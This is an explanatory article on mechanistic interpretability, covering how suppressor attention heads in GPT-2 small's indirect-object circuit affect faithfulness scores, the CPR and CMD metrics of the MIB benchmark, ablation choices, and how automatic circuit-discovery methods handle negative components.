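With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is barely better than patching heads one at a time. Its larger advantage in the first row comes from choosing the best settings for each task using the same scores the table reports, which favours the method. Among the one-at-a-time rankings, the signed version does better than ranking by size alone, which would place a head like 10.7 near the top even though removing it helps the model on the task.

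On the slowest task, training JuntaLearner on Llama-3.1-8B, the largest model, took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for patching every head separately. On the smaller models, JuntaLearner was slower than separate patching.

On all three models, the researchers estimated that starting with large sets of heads and shrinking them gave better rankings than training on single heads throughout. Holding later heads fixed was less useful. It ranked the name movers above their backups, but fixing all the eligible later heads during training lowered the scores on GPT-2 small and Llama. On Qwen3 it improved the net score but reduced the kill score. This is possibly because the two techniques overlap, since a set that contains both a name mover and its backup already shows their joint effect.

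## How does a faithfulness score change when the negative heads are left out?

Leaving the negative heads out of a circuit raises its logit difference. This makes the circuit look more faithful if its logit difference was below the full model's, but makes it overshoot if the two already matched. In GPT-2 small, a simple circuit without these heads came closer to the model's average score than the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed to explain the task.

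### Three criteria for judging a circuit

To measure faithfulness, Wang and colleagues replace the output of every attention head outside a circuit C with its average over ABC prompts. They write F(C) for the mean logit difference that results on IOI sentences. Their circuit also lists the token positions at which each head matters, so they replace a circuit head's output at all other positions too. If M is the full model, then

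faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

A gap of 0 means the circuit and the full model have the same score. The full model scores 3.56 and the 26-head circuit scores 0.46 (13%) lower, which the researchers describe as 87% of the model's performance. Because the formula takes the absolute value, a circuit that scored 0.46 higher than the model would have the same gap.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of what the model does. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model with two identical circuits that work in parallel, where either one is enough to produce the answer. An explanation that mentions only the first circuit is perfectly faithful. But if researchers remove that circuit from the model, the model still answers correctly using the second, while the explanation has nothing left. Their second criterion, completeness, therefore requires the circuit and the model to remain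 alike when the same heads are removed from both. For every set K of heads in the circuit, the following should be small:

incompleteness = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

Here C \ K means the circuit without the heads in K. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, so the researchers tested a sample. They tried ten random sets, then each class of heads, then sets built up one head at a time by a search for large changes. The random sets and the classes gave small scores, which suggested that the circuit was complete. But the search found sets with scores of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's whole logit difference.

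The third criterion, minimality, checks that the circuit contains no idle heads. For each head v, there should be some set K of other heads in the circuit such that removing v as well makes a difference:

minimality score = |F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

The set K is included because a head with a backup can seem unimportant until the backup is removed. Each of the 26 heads changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the model's score.

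This criterion also uses an absolute value, so a head that lowers the logit difference can pass as easily as one that raises it. Head 10.7 scores 0.94, the fifth highest of the 26 heads, and head 11.10 scores 0.80, while name mover 9.9 scores only 0.36. The ranking is rough because the researchers chose a different K for different heads, but it shows that the negative heads have a considerable effect.

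### How two omissions can cancel

Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler 13-head circuit, which they call naive. The naive circuit contains the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, the two previous token heads, two duplicate token heads and two induction heads. It leaves out both negative heads and all eight backup heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit.

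A circuit's gap is roughly the sum of what the omitted heads contribute. If some of them raise the logit difference and others lower it, the omissions can cancel. Suppose a model has two name movers, which add 3 and 1 to the logit difference, and a suppressor that subtracts a quarter of what the name movers add. The model scores 4 − 1 = 3. A circuit with only the first name mover also scores 3, so its faithfulness is perfect even though it omits two of the three components.

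A completeness test can expose this. With the first name mover removed from both, the circuit scores 0 and the model scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The naive circuit failed in the same way, scoring much lower than the full model when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads. Their own circuit did better on these tests, but the more aggressive search found similarly large incompleteness scores for both circuits.

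The naive circuit can't show how much of this is due to the negative heads. It omits 13 of the 26 heads, and only two of those 13 are negative. The others include two of the weaker induction heads and a duplicate token head. A fairer comparison removes only the two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10.

### The same circuit with two starting values

Wang and colleagues report this comparison in an appendix table of the sets they used to test minimality. The last two columns of the table below compare each figure with the full model's 3.56.

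| Circuit | Logit difference | Gap from the model | Share of the model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 heads | 2.62 | 0.94 | 74% |
| Without 11.10 | 3.13 | 0.43 | 88% |
| Without 10.7 | 3.27 | 0.29 | 92% |
| Without both | 4.07 | 0.51 | 114% |

Removing either negative head brings the circuit closer to the model. Removing both makes the circuit overshoot the model, but by less than it originally fell short. The rise from removing both is 1.45, more than the 1.16 sum of their separate effects. This is consistent with McDougall and colleagues' finding, on ordinary text, that head 11.10 suppresses more when 10.7 is absent.

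These figures conflict with the paper's main text, which gives a gap of 0.46 and 87% of the model's performance. Those values imply that the 26-head circuit scores 3.10, but the table puts it at 2.62. Someone who took the starting gap from the main text and the final gap from the table would conclude that removing both heads widens the gap from 0.46 to 0.51, making the circuit slightly less faithful. In the table alone, the gap shrinks from 0.94 to 0.51.

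The two comparisons therefore have to stay separate:

| Source of the figures | Gap with the negative heads | Gap without them | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main text | 0.46 | 0.1 | The simpler circuit also lacks 11 other heads |
| Appendix table | 0.94 | 0.51 | Nothing |

In both, the circuit without the negative heads is closer to the model. The preprint does not explain why the two starting values differ. The circuit has 26 heads in the preprint and 28 in the abstract that Wang and colleagues published at the ICLR conference in 2023, so its membership seems to have changed. The two values may come from different versions of the circuit or different samples of sentences.

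The mismatch also affects the evidence for completeness. In the table, the circuit scores 2.11 without its three name movers, while the full model without them still scores about 3.4. This gap of roughly 1.3 is hard to reconcile with the statement that removing whole classes of heads gave only small incompleteness scores.

The appendix also lists four of the sets that exposed incompleteness, and three of them contain head 10.7. Heads 9.9, 5.8 and 2.2 also each appear in three of the four, so this is weak evidence that the circuit is missing something connected with the negative heads, such as another head that responds to them. The search procedure, as printed, will also often choose a head with a large effect, such as 10.7, whether or not the circuit lacks anything related to it. At each step it draws ten heads from the circuit at random and picks the one whose removal changes the circuit's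 own score the most, in either direction. The researchers compared the resulting sets with the full model only after the search, and kept the worst.

To show that the weaker induction heads 5.8 and 5.9 matter, the researchers first removed the negative heads 10.7 and 11.10. Removing 5.8 then lowered the score from 4.07 to 3.83, and removing 5.9 lowered it to 3.33. When the negative heads are present, they may hide such effects through self-repair. If so, a circuit without them would be more sensitive to damage than the model it is meant to explain, even if the two had equal average scores.

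### Faithfulness as a ratio

The gap in logit difference is hard to compare across tasks and models, because a gap of 0.5 is small for a model that scores 10 and large for one that scores 1. Later work therefore mostly uses a ratio. MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, defines it as

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, C the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the empty circuit, in which every component is ablated. If f is 0, the circuit does no better than the empty one. If f is 1, it scores the same as the full model. A negative f means that it does worse than having no circuit at all.

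When f is above 1, the circuit prefers the correct answer to the wrong one more strongly than the model does. In the appendix table, the circuit without its negative heads scores 4.07, so f is 1.14 if the empty circuit scores about 0. The circuit differs from the model by 14%, as much as a circuit with an f of 0.86 but in the opposite direction, so the result shouldn't be read as 114% faithfulness. An f above 1 suggests that the components outside the circuit work against the task on balance.

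The size of the overshoot also depends on the empty circuit's score, m(∅). Averages over ABC prompts favour neither name, so they should give an m(∅) near 0. MIB instead uses outputs from a counterfactual prompt with a different correct answer, which push the model towards that answer and can make m(∅) negative. If m(∅) were −3.56, the negative of the full model's score, a circuit that scored 4.07 would have an f of 7.63 / 7.12, or 1.07. This is half the overshoot that the same circuit score would give if m(∅) were 0.

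### CPR and CMD

Each value of f applies to a circuit of one size, and the choice of size is somewhat arbitrary, so MIB evaluates a series of circuits of different sizes. A method gives every connection in the model an importance score, and the benchmark builds circuits from the highest-scoring 0.1% of connections, then 0.2%, and so on up to 50%. Let k be the share of the model's connections in a circuit. MIB summarizes the curve of f against k in two ways.

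CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and lower is better.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition based on MIB and explains when to use each score. CPR suits researchers who want to find the parts that make a model perform a task well, while CMD suits those who want to explain the whole algorithm behind a behaviour, even an undesirable one. Components that lower the logit difference hurt task performance, but a full explanation has to include them.

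An invented example shows how the scores treat components that suppress the right answer. A model has some of these suppressors and some helpers, which are components that help with the task. The helpers add a total of 1.4 to f and the suppressors subtract 0.4, so f is 1.0 for the full model. Three methods each produce a small circuit, a medium one and the full model. Method A adds helpers and suppressors in similar proportions, method B adds the suppressors last, and method C adds them first.

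| Method | Small circuit | Medium circuit | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 | 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9 | 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0 |
| B | 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 | 1.4 − 0 = 1.4 | 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0 |
| C | 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 | 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7 | 1.4 − 0.4 = 1.0 |

If we replace the integral with a plain average over the three sizes, CPR is the mean of f and CMD is the mean distance of f from 1.

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
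|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| B | 1.03 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.63 | 0.37 |

Method B has the best CPR because its medium circuit contains every helper and no suppressors. It does worse than Method A on CMD because this circuit scores 0.4 above the model. Method C is worst on both metrics.

The two scores are closely related. If f never exceeds 1, the area under the curve and the area above it fill the whole square, so CPR and CMD add up to 1, as they do for A and C. Any overshoot counts towards both:

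CPR + CMD = 1 + 2 × (area of the curve above 1)

For B, the area above 1 is 0.4 / 3, or 0.13, and the sum is 1.27. This also means CPR can't differ from 1 by more than CMD if both scores are for the same circuits.

On MIB, the CPR and CMD scores usually don't come from the same circuits. For indirect-object sentences in GPT-2 small, Arad and colleagues list eight methods with a CMD of 0.02 or 0.03. If the same circuits had produced the CPR scores, every CPR would lie between 0.97 and 1.03, but the published scores range from 1.20 to 2.43. The circuits differ because the benchmark ranks connections by signed importance for CPR and by absolute importance for CMD, so a strongly negative connection is added last for CPR and early for CMD.

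A CPR above 1 is only possible if some circuits score higher than the full model, and in these figures they score much higher. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives the circuit sizes and the rule for computing the area. Under that rule, the full model contributes 0.25 to every CPR because its f is always 1, which is why a random ranking scores about 0.25 on GPT-2 small. For a CPR of 2.43, the smaller circuits must have an average f of about 2.9. Their preference for the right name, measured from the empty circuit, is therefore almost three times as strong as the model's. Such circuits may be good at the task, but they are poor descriptions of how GPT-2 small behaves.

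### Does CMD penalize finding the suppressors?

Edin and colleagues object to how CMD treats methods like C. MIB ranks connections by absolute importance when computing CMD, so a method that correctly identifies a strong suppressor adds it to the circuit early. The suppressor lowers f, which moves the circuit further from the model and makes its CMD worse. They conclude that methods are "penalized for correctly detecting negative components", and they report CMD only in an appendix.

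In the invented example, C correctly rated the suppressors as having a strong effect and included them from the start, but it has the worst CMD of the three. A method that missed one or two suppressors could score better than C simply because its small circuits would have a higher logit difference. That result is wrong if the benchmark is meant to identify methods that detect the components that matter.

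CMD measures how closely circuits match the model's behavior at every size, rather than whether a method detects important components. This is consistent with MIB's stated aim of explaining the whole algorithm. At the smallest size, C's circuit has an f of 0.2, so it reproduces very little of the model's preference for the correct answer. Someone who used it to explain the model would be misled, even though every component in it is important. B's circuits contain only helpers at first, and they also score worse once they overshoot.

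The objection is still partly right, because circuits can match the model's behavior at every size without explaining it. A method can get a good CMD if its errors cancel, as they did in the naive circuit. CMD would be the same whether Method A found the right balance of helpers and suppressors or left out equal amounts of each.

The practical effect of this problem depends on how much weight MIB gives each circuit size. Circuits with up to 1% of the model's connections cover only 1% of the range of k, so a suppressor that enters early worsens the score only slightly if the helpers are added soon after. In the published calculation, the circuit with 50% of the connections has 40% of the weight. This may be one reason why the methods in the competition have such low CMD scores on GPT-2 small, even though the rankings used to compute those scores place strong suppressors high. The invented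 example exaggerates the penalty because it gives the small circuit a third of the weight.

Head 10.7 would have little to suppress in a circuit without the name movers 9.6 and 9.9, so the example is also wrong to assume that a suppressor subtracts the same amount in every circuit. Adding 10.7 before them should barely lower f. Its larger effect on f would appear only once the name movers were added, when it would be doing what it does in the full model.

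CPR has the opposite bias. Identifying suppressors can raise a method's CPR only if the method then excludes them by ranking them last. Edin and colleagues introduce GIM, which averages a CPR of 2.13 across tasks and models, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method they could compare on all of them. On CMD, GIM does about as well as that earlier method. They suggest that GIM may do better on CPR because it is better at telling positive importance from negative. That would be an advantage, but a high CPR doesn't show that the resulting circuit works the way the model does.

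Neither score directly measures whether a method has found the suppressors. Researchers could test that separately by comparing the sign of each component's importance score with the effect of ablating that component. CMD was built to measure whether a circuit of a given size behaves like the model, and C's poor score is correct on that question.

### How the ablation changes the score

All these scores depend on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues retested Wang and colleagues' circuit under different procedures and found that its faithfulness could be well below 87% or well above 100%. They calculated faithfulness as the circuit's logit difference divided by the model's, without subtracting an empty circuit's logit difference.

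| Change in procedure | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Much higher |
| Use outputs from one ABC prompt instead of an average | Lower, though not clearly so when ablating connections |
| Ignore the token positions listed in the circuit | Lower |
| Average over more ABC prompts | Higher |
| Test only sentences that mention the subject first | Higher than for sentences that mention it second |
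| Calculate the percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The first change, ablating connections instead of heads, is the most relevant to the negative heads. Ablating a connection changes the input of only one later component, so researchers can make each head in the circuit read only from the heads it is connected to in the circuit. Miller and colleagues point out that Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by ablating heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections and took the listed positions into account, the median score was well above 100%. They find this concerning because this test best matches the original claim.

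Copy suppression may explain the overshoot, although Miller and colleagues did not test this. The 2022 study did not identify a connection from the name movers to the negative heads. If the tested circuit lacks that connection, the negative heads are in the circuit but can't suppress the name movers' prediction because they never receive it. One could check this by adding the missing connections and seeing whether the score falls towards 100%.

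The result in the last row of the table depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Wang and colleagues' method averages first, giving 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Taking the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to about 138%. In a post about the work, Miller and colleagues call the second calculation more natural. It is also less stable, because dividing by a logit difference close to zero can give an enormous percentage. Miller and colleagues found individual prompts with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

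Scores vary widely even without these extreme outliers, with the middle half of the prompts covering a range of up to 50 percentage points. Errors can therefore cancel across prompts, as they can across heads. A circuit that overshoots on some prompts and falls short on others can match the model's average while misdescribing the model's behavior on most of them. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst cases along with the average.

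Miller and colleagues also argue that a set of prompts alone doesn't determine the correct circuit, because the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Their evidence comes from Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so that researchers know how the model works. One such model calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x, and one of its attention heads uses a connection from the input only to read token positions. Positions are the same in every prompt, so replacing the input with that of another prompt preserves this information, and the connection seems unnecessary. The connection becomes essential if the input is replaced with zeros, which destroys the information. Earlier researchers had taken the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer, then searched for it with methods that substitute values from other prompts.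 When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the search as for the right answer, all three methods they tried recovered the circuit perfectly.

On the IOI task, replacing a head's output with its average over ABC prompts preserves the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, whereas zero ablation would test that mechanism too. The negative head 10.7 probably also lowers the scores of names on ABC prompts, because other heads are copying names there, so its average output would still lower names in general when the head is left out. The ablated circuit loses the part of the head's output that singles out "Mary", which is the part that affects the logit difference. A measure that includes more than two names could also be sensitive to the part that remains.

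### Later attempts at fairer tests

MIB deals with some of these problems by fixing the prompts, the counterfactuals and the type of ablation, so that every method is scored on the same test. The choice of ablation still affects the results, as Arad and colleagues' tables show. Edge attribution patching, a widely used method, estimates the importance of connections from gradients. When it used averages to find circuits for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, and the benchmark then tested them with counterfactuals, its CPR was 0.29, close to random. When counterfactuals were used for both, the CPR was 1.20, and CMD improved from 0.29 to 0.03. This fits the Tracr result, but on Qwen-2.5 the same change lowered the CPR from 0.71 to 0.26.

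*An Evaluation of Circuit Evaluation Metrics* sets out limitations of all three of Wang and colleagues' criteria. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) builds on those criteria to test whether proposed circuits meet the standards researchers set for them.

Cancelling effects can still mislead any test that ablates everything outside the circuit at once. A discussion under the title *Weight Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* includes the argument that, in a large enough model, one can get almost any result from very few components by choosing which important ones to ablate so that their effects cancel. The suggested remedy is to ablate random subsets of the components outside the circuit, or subsets chosen to do as much damage as possible.

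Ablating different sets of the heads that the naive circuit omits would show whether those heads matter. If the negative heads and backup heads play no part, the score should stay the same whichever of them researchers ablate. But ablating only the negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, would raise the score, and ablating other omitted heads would lower it or leave it unchanged. The completeness test removes only heads that belong to the circuit, so it can detect missing negative heads only indirectly, through how the rest of the model responds.

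## Do automatic methods of finding circuits pick up components that work against the task?

Some automatic methods keep components like heads 10.7 and 11.10 while others discard them, and a single method can do either depending on its settings. Most methods first estimate how much each component or connection matters, then select some for the circuit. A suppressor can be left out because its estimated importance is near zero or because the selection rule excludes it.

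### Signed and absolute ranking

Suppose a model has four components that contribute independently to the logit difference.

| Component | Contribution |
|---|---|
| A | +2.0 |
| B | +0.5 |
| C | −1.5 |
| D | −0.1 |

The full model scores 0.9, and the circuit is limited to two components. Ranking the components by signed effect gives the order A, B, D, C, so the circuit is A and B. It scores 2.5, almost three times the full model's score. Ranking them by absolute effect gives the order A, C, B, D, so the circuit is A and C, which scores 0.5.

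Signed ranking puts C, a strong suppressor, last, even below D, which has little effect. If the circuit is limited to three components, absolute ranking includes C but leaves out B, which helps the task. At that size, the signed circuit scores 2.4 and the absolute circuit scores 1.0.

Mueller and colleagues consider both kinds of circuit legitimate, so their benchmark, MIB, has separate CPR and CMD scores. They point out that some studies search for one kind and then evaluate it as if it were the other.

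### Which score registers a suppressor

Researchers can rank a suppressor only if the patching experiment detects it, which depends on the score used. Suppose they run GPT-2 small on a prompt where the answer is John. The model gives John a probability of about 49% and Mary about 1.4%, a ratio of about 35 to 1. They then replace one head's output with its output from a prompt where the answer is Mary.

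| Inserted output | Change in logit difference | Mary's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Name mover that adds 2 to Mary's logit | +2 | Rises from 1.4% to 9.5% |
| Negative head that subtracts 2 from it | −2 | Falls from 1.4% to 0.2% |

The heads are equally strong, but the name mover changes the probability by about 8 percentage points and the negative head by only about 1. Unlike the logit difference, which has no lower limit, a probability that starts near zero can't fall much, so an experiment scored by probability could miss the negative head.

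The problem is smaller if researchers start from the original prompt and remove heads. The model then starts by giving Mary a probability of 49%. Removing the name mover lowers this to 12%, and removing the negative head raises it to 88%, so both effects are easy to see. But if the model had started at 99%, removing a negative head could add at most one percentage point.

Mueller and colleagues use the logit difference as their score, as Zhang and Nanda recommended based on experiments. Mueller and colleagues add that no score is perfect, since the score partly defines the task.

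KL divergence, which compares the predictions for all tokens, also detects both heads. Removing the name mover on the original prompt changes the predictions by 0.43 nats, and removing the negative head changes them by 0.44. But KL divergence is never negative, so it can show that a component matters but not whether it helps or hurts.

### Greedy pruning

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the patching experiments researchers had been doing by hand.

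1. Start with all the connections in the model, about 32,000 in GPT-2 small.
2. Work back from the output towards the input. Take each connection in turn and replace what it carries with its value on a corrupted prompt.
3. Delete the connection for good if this makes the circuit's predictions only slightly worse at matching the model's. Otherwise restore it.

If G is the full model, H the current circuit and H′ the circuit without the connection, ACDC deletes the connection when

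KL(G‖H′) − KL(G‖H) < τ

The threshold τ is a positive number that the researcher chooses. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

Conmy and colleagues also tried the logit difference in place of KL divergence. ACDC then deletes a connection if the deletion lowers the circuit's logit difference by less than τ. (The paper's appendix prints the terms of its general rule in the opposite order, presumably by mistake, which would delete the helpers instead.) In the invented model, deleting C raises the logit difference from 0.9 to 2.4. An increase always meets the condition for deletion, so ACDC deletes C however strong it is.

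In experiments on the IOI task, ACDC did not recover the negative heads when it used the logit difference. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds, where it also kept many other connections.

KL divergence is as sensitive to suppressors as to helpers, so the second result needs another explanation. Two explanations are consistent with the rule. Each connection of the negative heads may change the predictions too little to survive a higher threshold. Or ACDC may already have deleted some helpers, leaving a circuit that gives Mary too low a probability, in which case deleting a suppressor would bring the circuit closer to the model.

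Conmy and colleagues considered two other logit-difference rules that do not automatically reject suppressors. One deletes a connection only if removing it changes the score by less than τ in either direction. This rule would keep C, but on the IOI task it recovered the known circuit less well than even the ordinary logit-difference rule.

The other rule tries to match the model's score:

|F(H′) − F(G)| − |F(H) − F(G)| < τ

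where F is the logit difference. Conmy and colleagues found this unstable because its treatment of a component depends on whether the circuit currently scores above or below the model. In one run of an early version of ACDC that maximized the logit difference, the circuit's score ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, while the model's was about 3.55. A circuit at 5.0 could lose a helper worth 2.9 and end up no further from the model. A circuit at 1.5 could lose a suppressor worth 2 and end up closer. The result therefore depends on the order in which ACDC tests the connections.

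### Attribution patching

ACDC has to run the model again for each connection it tests. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the model's gradients, which measure how much the score would change if a component's output changed slightly:

estimated effect = (a − a′) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is the component's output on the original prompt, a′ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and m is the score. The estimate is positive for a helper and negative for a suppressor. Whether a suppressor enters the circuit depends on how researchers then rank the estimates.

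An older method for pruning attention heads, which Conmy and colleagues call HISP, uses nearly the same formula but takes the absolute value on each prompt before averaging. A component that adds 1 on half the prompts and subtracts 1 on the others has an average signed effect of 0, but HISP gives it a score of 1. HISP also gives strong suppressors high scores, so it can include them in a small circuit, but it does not identify them as suppressors.

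Conmy and colleagues compared how well these methods recovered the connections in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand. They used the area under the ROC curve, which measures how reliably a method ranks connections in the known circuit above the others. The area is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for a random one.

| Method | Using KL divergence | Using the logit difference |
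|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.869 | 0.589 |
| Learned mask | 0.823 | 0.707 |
| HISP | 0.789 | 0.836 |

Switching the metric to the logit difference made ACDC and the learned mask perform worse, since both then favour circuits with a high logit difference. It slightly helped HISP, which ignores the sign of a component's effect. These results fit the idea that rejecting suppressors hurts performance, but only two of the circuit's 26 heads are negative, so they probably don't explain all of ACDC's drop.

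Attribution patching can also get the size or sign of an effect wrong, because a gradient describes only small changes. Suppose the score rises by 2 as a head's output grows from zero to half its normal strength, then stays level as the output grows the rest of the way. The gradient at normal strength is 0, so the method estimates no effect, even though removing the head would lower the score by 2.

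Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points between the corrupted and original values. With points at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of normal strength, the slopes are 4, 4, 0, 0 and 0. Their average gives an estimated effect of 1.6, much closer to 2. Mueller and colleagues tested a version that varies the model's input and another that varies the activations layer by layer. Both used five steps, but the second is slower because it repeats them for every layer.

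Integrated gradients also make it possible to use KL divergence. Plain attribution patching takes the gradient at the intact model, where the KL divergence from the model's own predictions is at its minimum of 0. The gradient there is zero, so every component would get a score of 0. Plain attribution patching therefore needs a task score such as the logit difference, which separates helpers from suppressors. Integrated gradients use intermediate points, where the predictions differ from the intact model's and the gradient is usually not zero.

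### Learned masks

Mask methods give each component or connection a number between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves its output intact and 0 replaces it completely. They adjust all the numbers together by gradient descent, so they can account for how components affect one another. Training includes a penalty for keeping too many components, and the methods round each number to 0 or 1 at the end.

Whether an automatic method keeps suppressors depends on its training objective. Subnetwork probing, one of the earlier methods, originally rewarded a high probability for the correct answer, so on IOI sentences, removing heads that lower the correct name's probability would improve the score. Conmy and colleagues changed the objective to KL divergence from the full model, so that removing a strong suppressor makes the score worse.

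Even so, they report that both ACDC and subnetwork probing tend to miss the negative name movers. The invented model, which scores 0.9, suggests how this could happen. Components A and C together score 0.5, but so does B alone. If a mask had to match only the model's score, keeping B would be the better choice, since it gets equally close with one component instead of two. That mask would leave out both the strongest helper and the strongest suppressor because they nearly cancel. KL divergence is harder to match this way because it covers every token, but the penalty on size still favors leaving both out.

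A later mask method replaces the corrupted prompts with random noise. Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, mix each head's output h with noise ε that has the same average and spread:

altered output = λh + (1 − λ)ε

Training sets the weights λ so that the altered model's predictions stay close to the original ones while as little information as possible gets through. The heads with the highest weights form the circuit. On the IOI task, this method recovered the 2022 circuit better than ACDC, subnetwork probing and attribution patching. The comparison covers the circuit as a whole and does not show where heads 10.7 and 11.10 ranked.

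This training objective favours keeping suppressors, but one of Bian and colleagues' tests favours leaving them out, because it treats a higher logit difference as better. With more than 90 heads, their circuits score about 4 and those found by competing methods score higher, which they count as a weakness of their own method. But if GPT-2 small scored near its usual 3.55 on these sentences, their larger circuits were closer to the model's logit difference than the competitors' were.

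### A method that does not use a task score

O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, report that their method finds both negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, and also head 2.2, a previous token head. They say ACDC needed a very low threshold to find such heads. Their method looks for heads whose output changes when the task is present, without ablating any.

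1. Collect the outputs of all 144 heads on ten prompts. Half are IOI sentences, and half are similar sentences with a third name and no correct answer.
2. Train a small sparse autoencoder to rewrite these outputs as combinations of 200 learned directions.
3. Label each head's output on each prompt with the direction that is most active in it.
4. Count how many labels a head has on IOI sentences but never on the others, and select the heads with high counts.

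This procedure doesn't depend on whether a head helps or hurts the task. If head 10.7 writes something different when a name repeats, the procedure can detect it as easily as it detects a name mover. It usually takes less than 15 seconds on GPT-2 small, whereas ACDC can take hours.

O'Neill and Bui tested the resulting circuit by replacing the output of every head outside it with that head's output on a prompt where the names' roles are changed.

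| Circuit | Heads | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 144 | 3.55 |
| O'Neill and Bui's circuit | 40 | 3.62 |
| Wang and colleagues' circuit | 26 | 4.11 |
| Random heads from outside O'Neill and Bui's circuit | 40 | −2.23 |

O'Neill and Bui say that their circuit performs slightly worse than the 2022 one, since 3.62 is lower than 4.11. As a description of the model it does better, because it differs from the model's score by only 0.07, compared with 0.56. (The 4.11 is not comparable with Wang and colleagues' own figures, since they replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over ABC prompts.)

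Finding both negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, is limited evidence for O'Neill and Bui's method. Their circuit contains 40 of the 144 heads, and a random choice of 40 would include both about 8% of the time. They also chose the selection threshold that best reproduced the 2022 circuit, which contains both heads. ACDC finds the negative heads too if the circuit is large enough, so a fair comparison would give both methods the same number of heads.

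The method also doesn't show whether a head affects the answer. A head may write something different on IOI sentences without any later component using it. Ablating the selected heads one by one would show which of them affect the answer and which work against the task.

### Comparisons since 2025

MIB tests these methods on several models and tasks. On average, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients on the inputs did best on both CPR and CMD. A mask method called uniform gradient sampling came close to it on CMD for some tasks but did worse on CPR. Mueller and colleagues expected this, because the mask method tries to preserve the model's behaviour instead of collecting only components that help.

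The table gives results for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, including two entries from the 2025 competition reported by Arad and colleagues.

| Method | CMD (lower is better) | CPR (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every connection separately | 0.02 | 2.30 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.03 | 1.20 |
| The same with integrated gradients on inputs | 0.03 | 1.85 |
| Competition entry: sign-based selection | 0.02 | 1.89 |
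| Competition entry: combination of four methods | 0.03 | 2.43 |

The methods hardly differ on CMD but differ widely on CPR, which depends on signed ranking. Perhaps the faster estimates identify which connections matter but often get their sign or order wrong. Patching each connection separately avoids that approximation, yet it did poorly on Qwen-2.5, with a CMD of 0.49. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because they used fewer examples for this slow method, or because the effects of ablating connections separately don't predict the effect of ablating many together.

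The sign-based entry, by Nikankin and colleagues, combines signed and absolute ranking by reserving a fixed share of the circuit for the connections with the largest positive effects and filling the rest by absolute effect. Suppose the invented model had another suppressor, E, with an effect of −1.8. A three-component circuit chosen by absolute effect would contain A, E and C and score −1.3, so it would rank the wrong name higher. Reserving two places for the components with the largest positive effects would give A, B and E, which scores 0.7.

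The team also recalculated each connection's estimated effect on many random resamples of the training prompts and removed connections whose effect kept changing sign. A suppressing connection passes this test if it lowers the correct name's logit in every resample, as the direct connections from 10.7 and 11.10 to the output probably would. Finally, instead of building the circuit step by step as usual, the team used an optimization that chooses the connections together.

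The combined approach matched or improved on integrated gradients for CMD on several tasks, but it did much worse on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1, where its CMD was 0.45 against 0.14. Another team got the best CPR on the IOI task in GPT-2 small by averaging the estimates of three attribution methods and a learned mask. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is the clear winner and that the best one depends on the score. Neither score shows whether a method included heads 10.7 or 11.10.

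### How reliable is the 2022 circuit as an answer key?

Measuring whether a method finds the negative heads requires a list of what it should find, and for GPT-2 small that list is usually the circuit from Wang and colleagues. Conmy and colleagues, whose version of the circuit has 1,041 connections, warn that it is not fully reliable. They think hand-made circuits like this one probably include some unnecessary connections and miss more important ones, so a method that disagrees with the list may be right.

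Agreement with the list is also little evidence that a method finds suppressors. A method that ranked the other 24 heads in the circuit above every head outside it, but put the two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, at the very bottom, would have an area under the ROC curve of 24/26, or 0.92. That is higher than the 0.88 that ACDC scored when Conmy and colleagues judged it on components instead of connections.

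MIB partly avoids relying on the 2022 circuit by including a model that researchers trained to do the IOI task with a known circuit. On this model, integrated gradients on activations scored 0.81, while patching each connection separately scored only 0.28, which is worse than random. But such a model can test whether a method finds suppressors only if its designers built some in.

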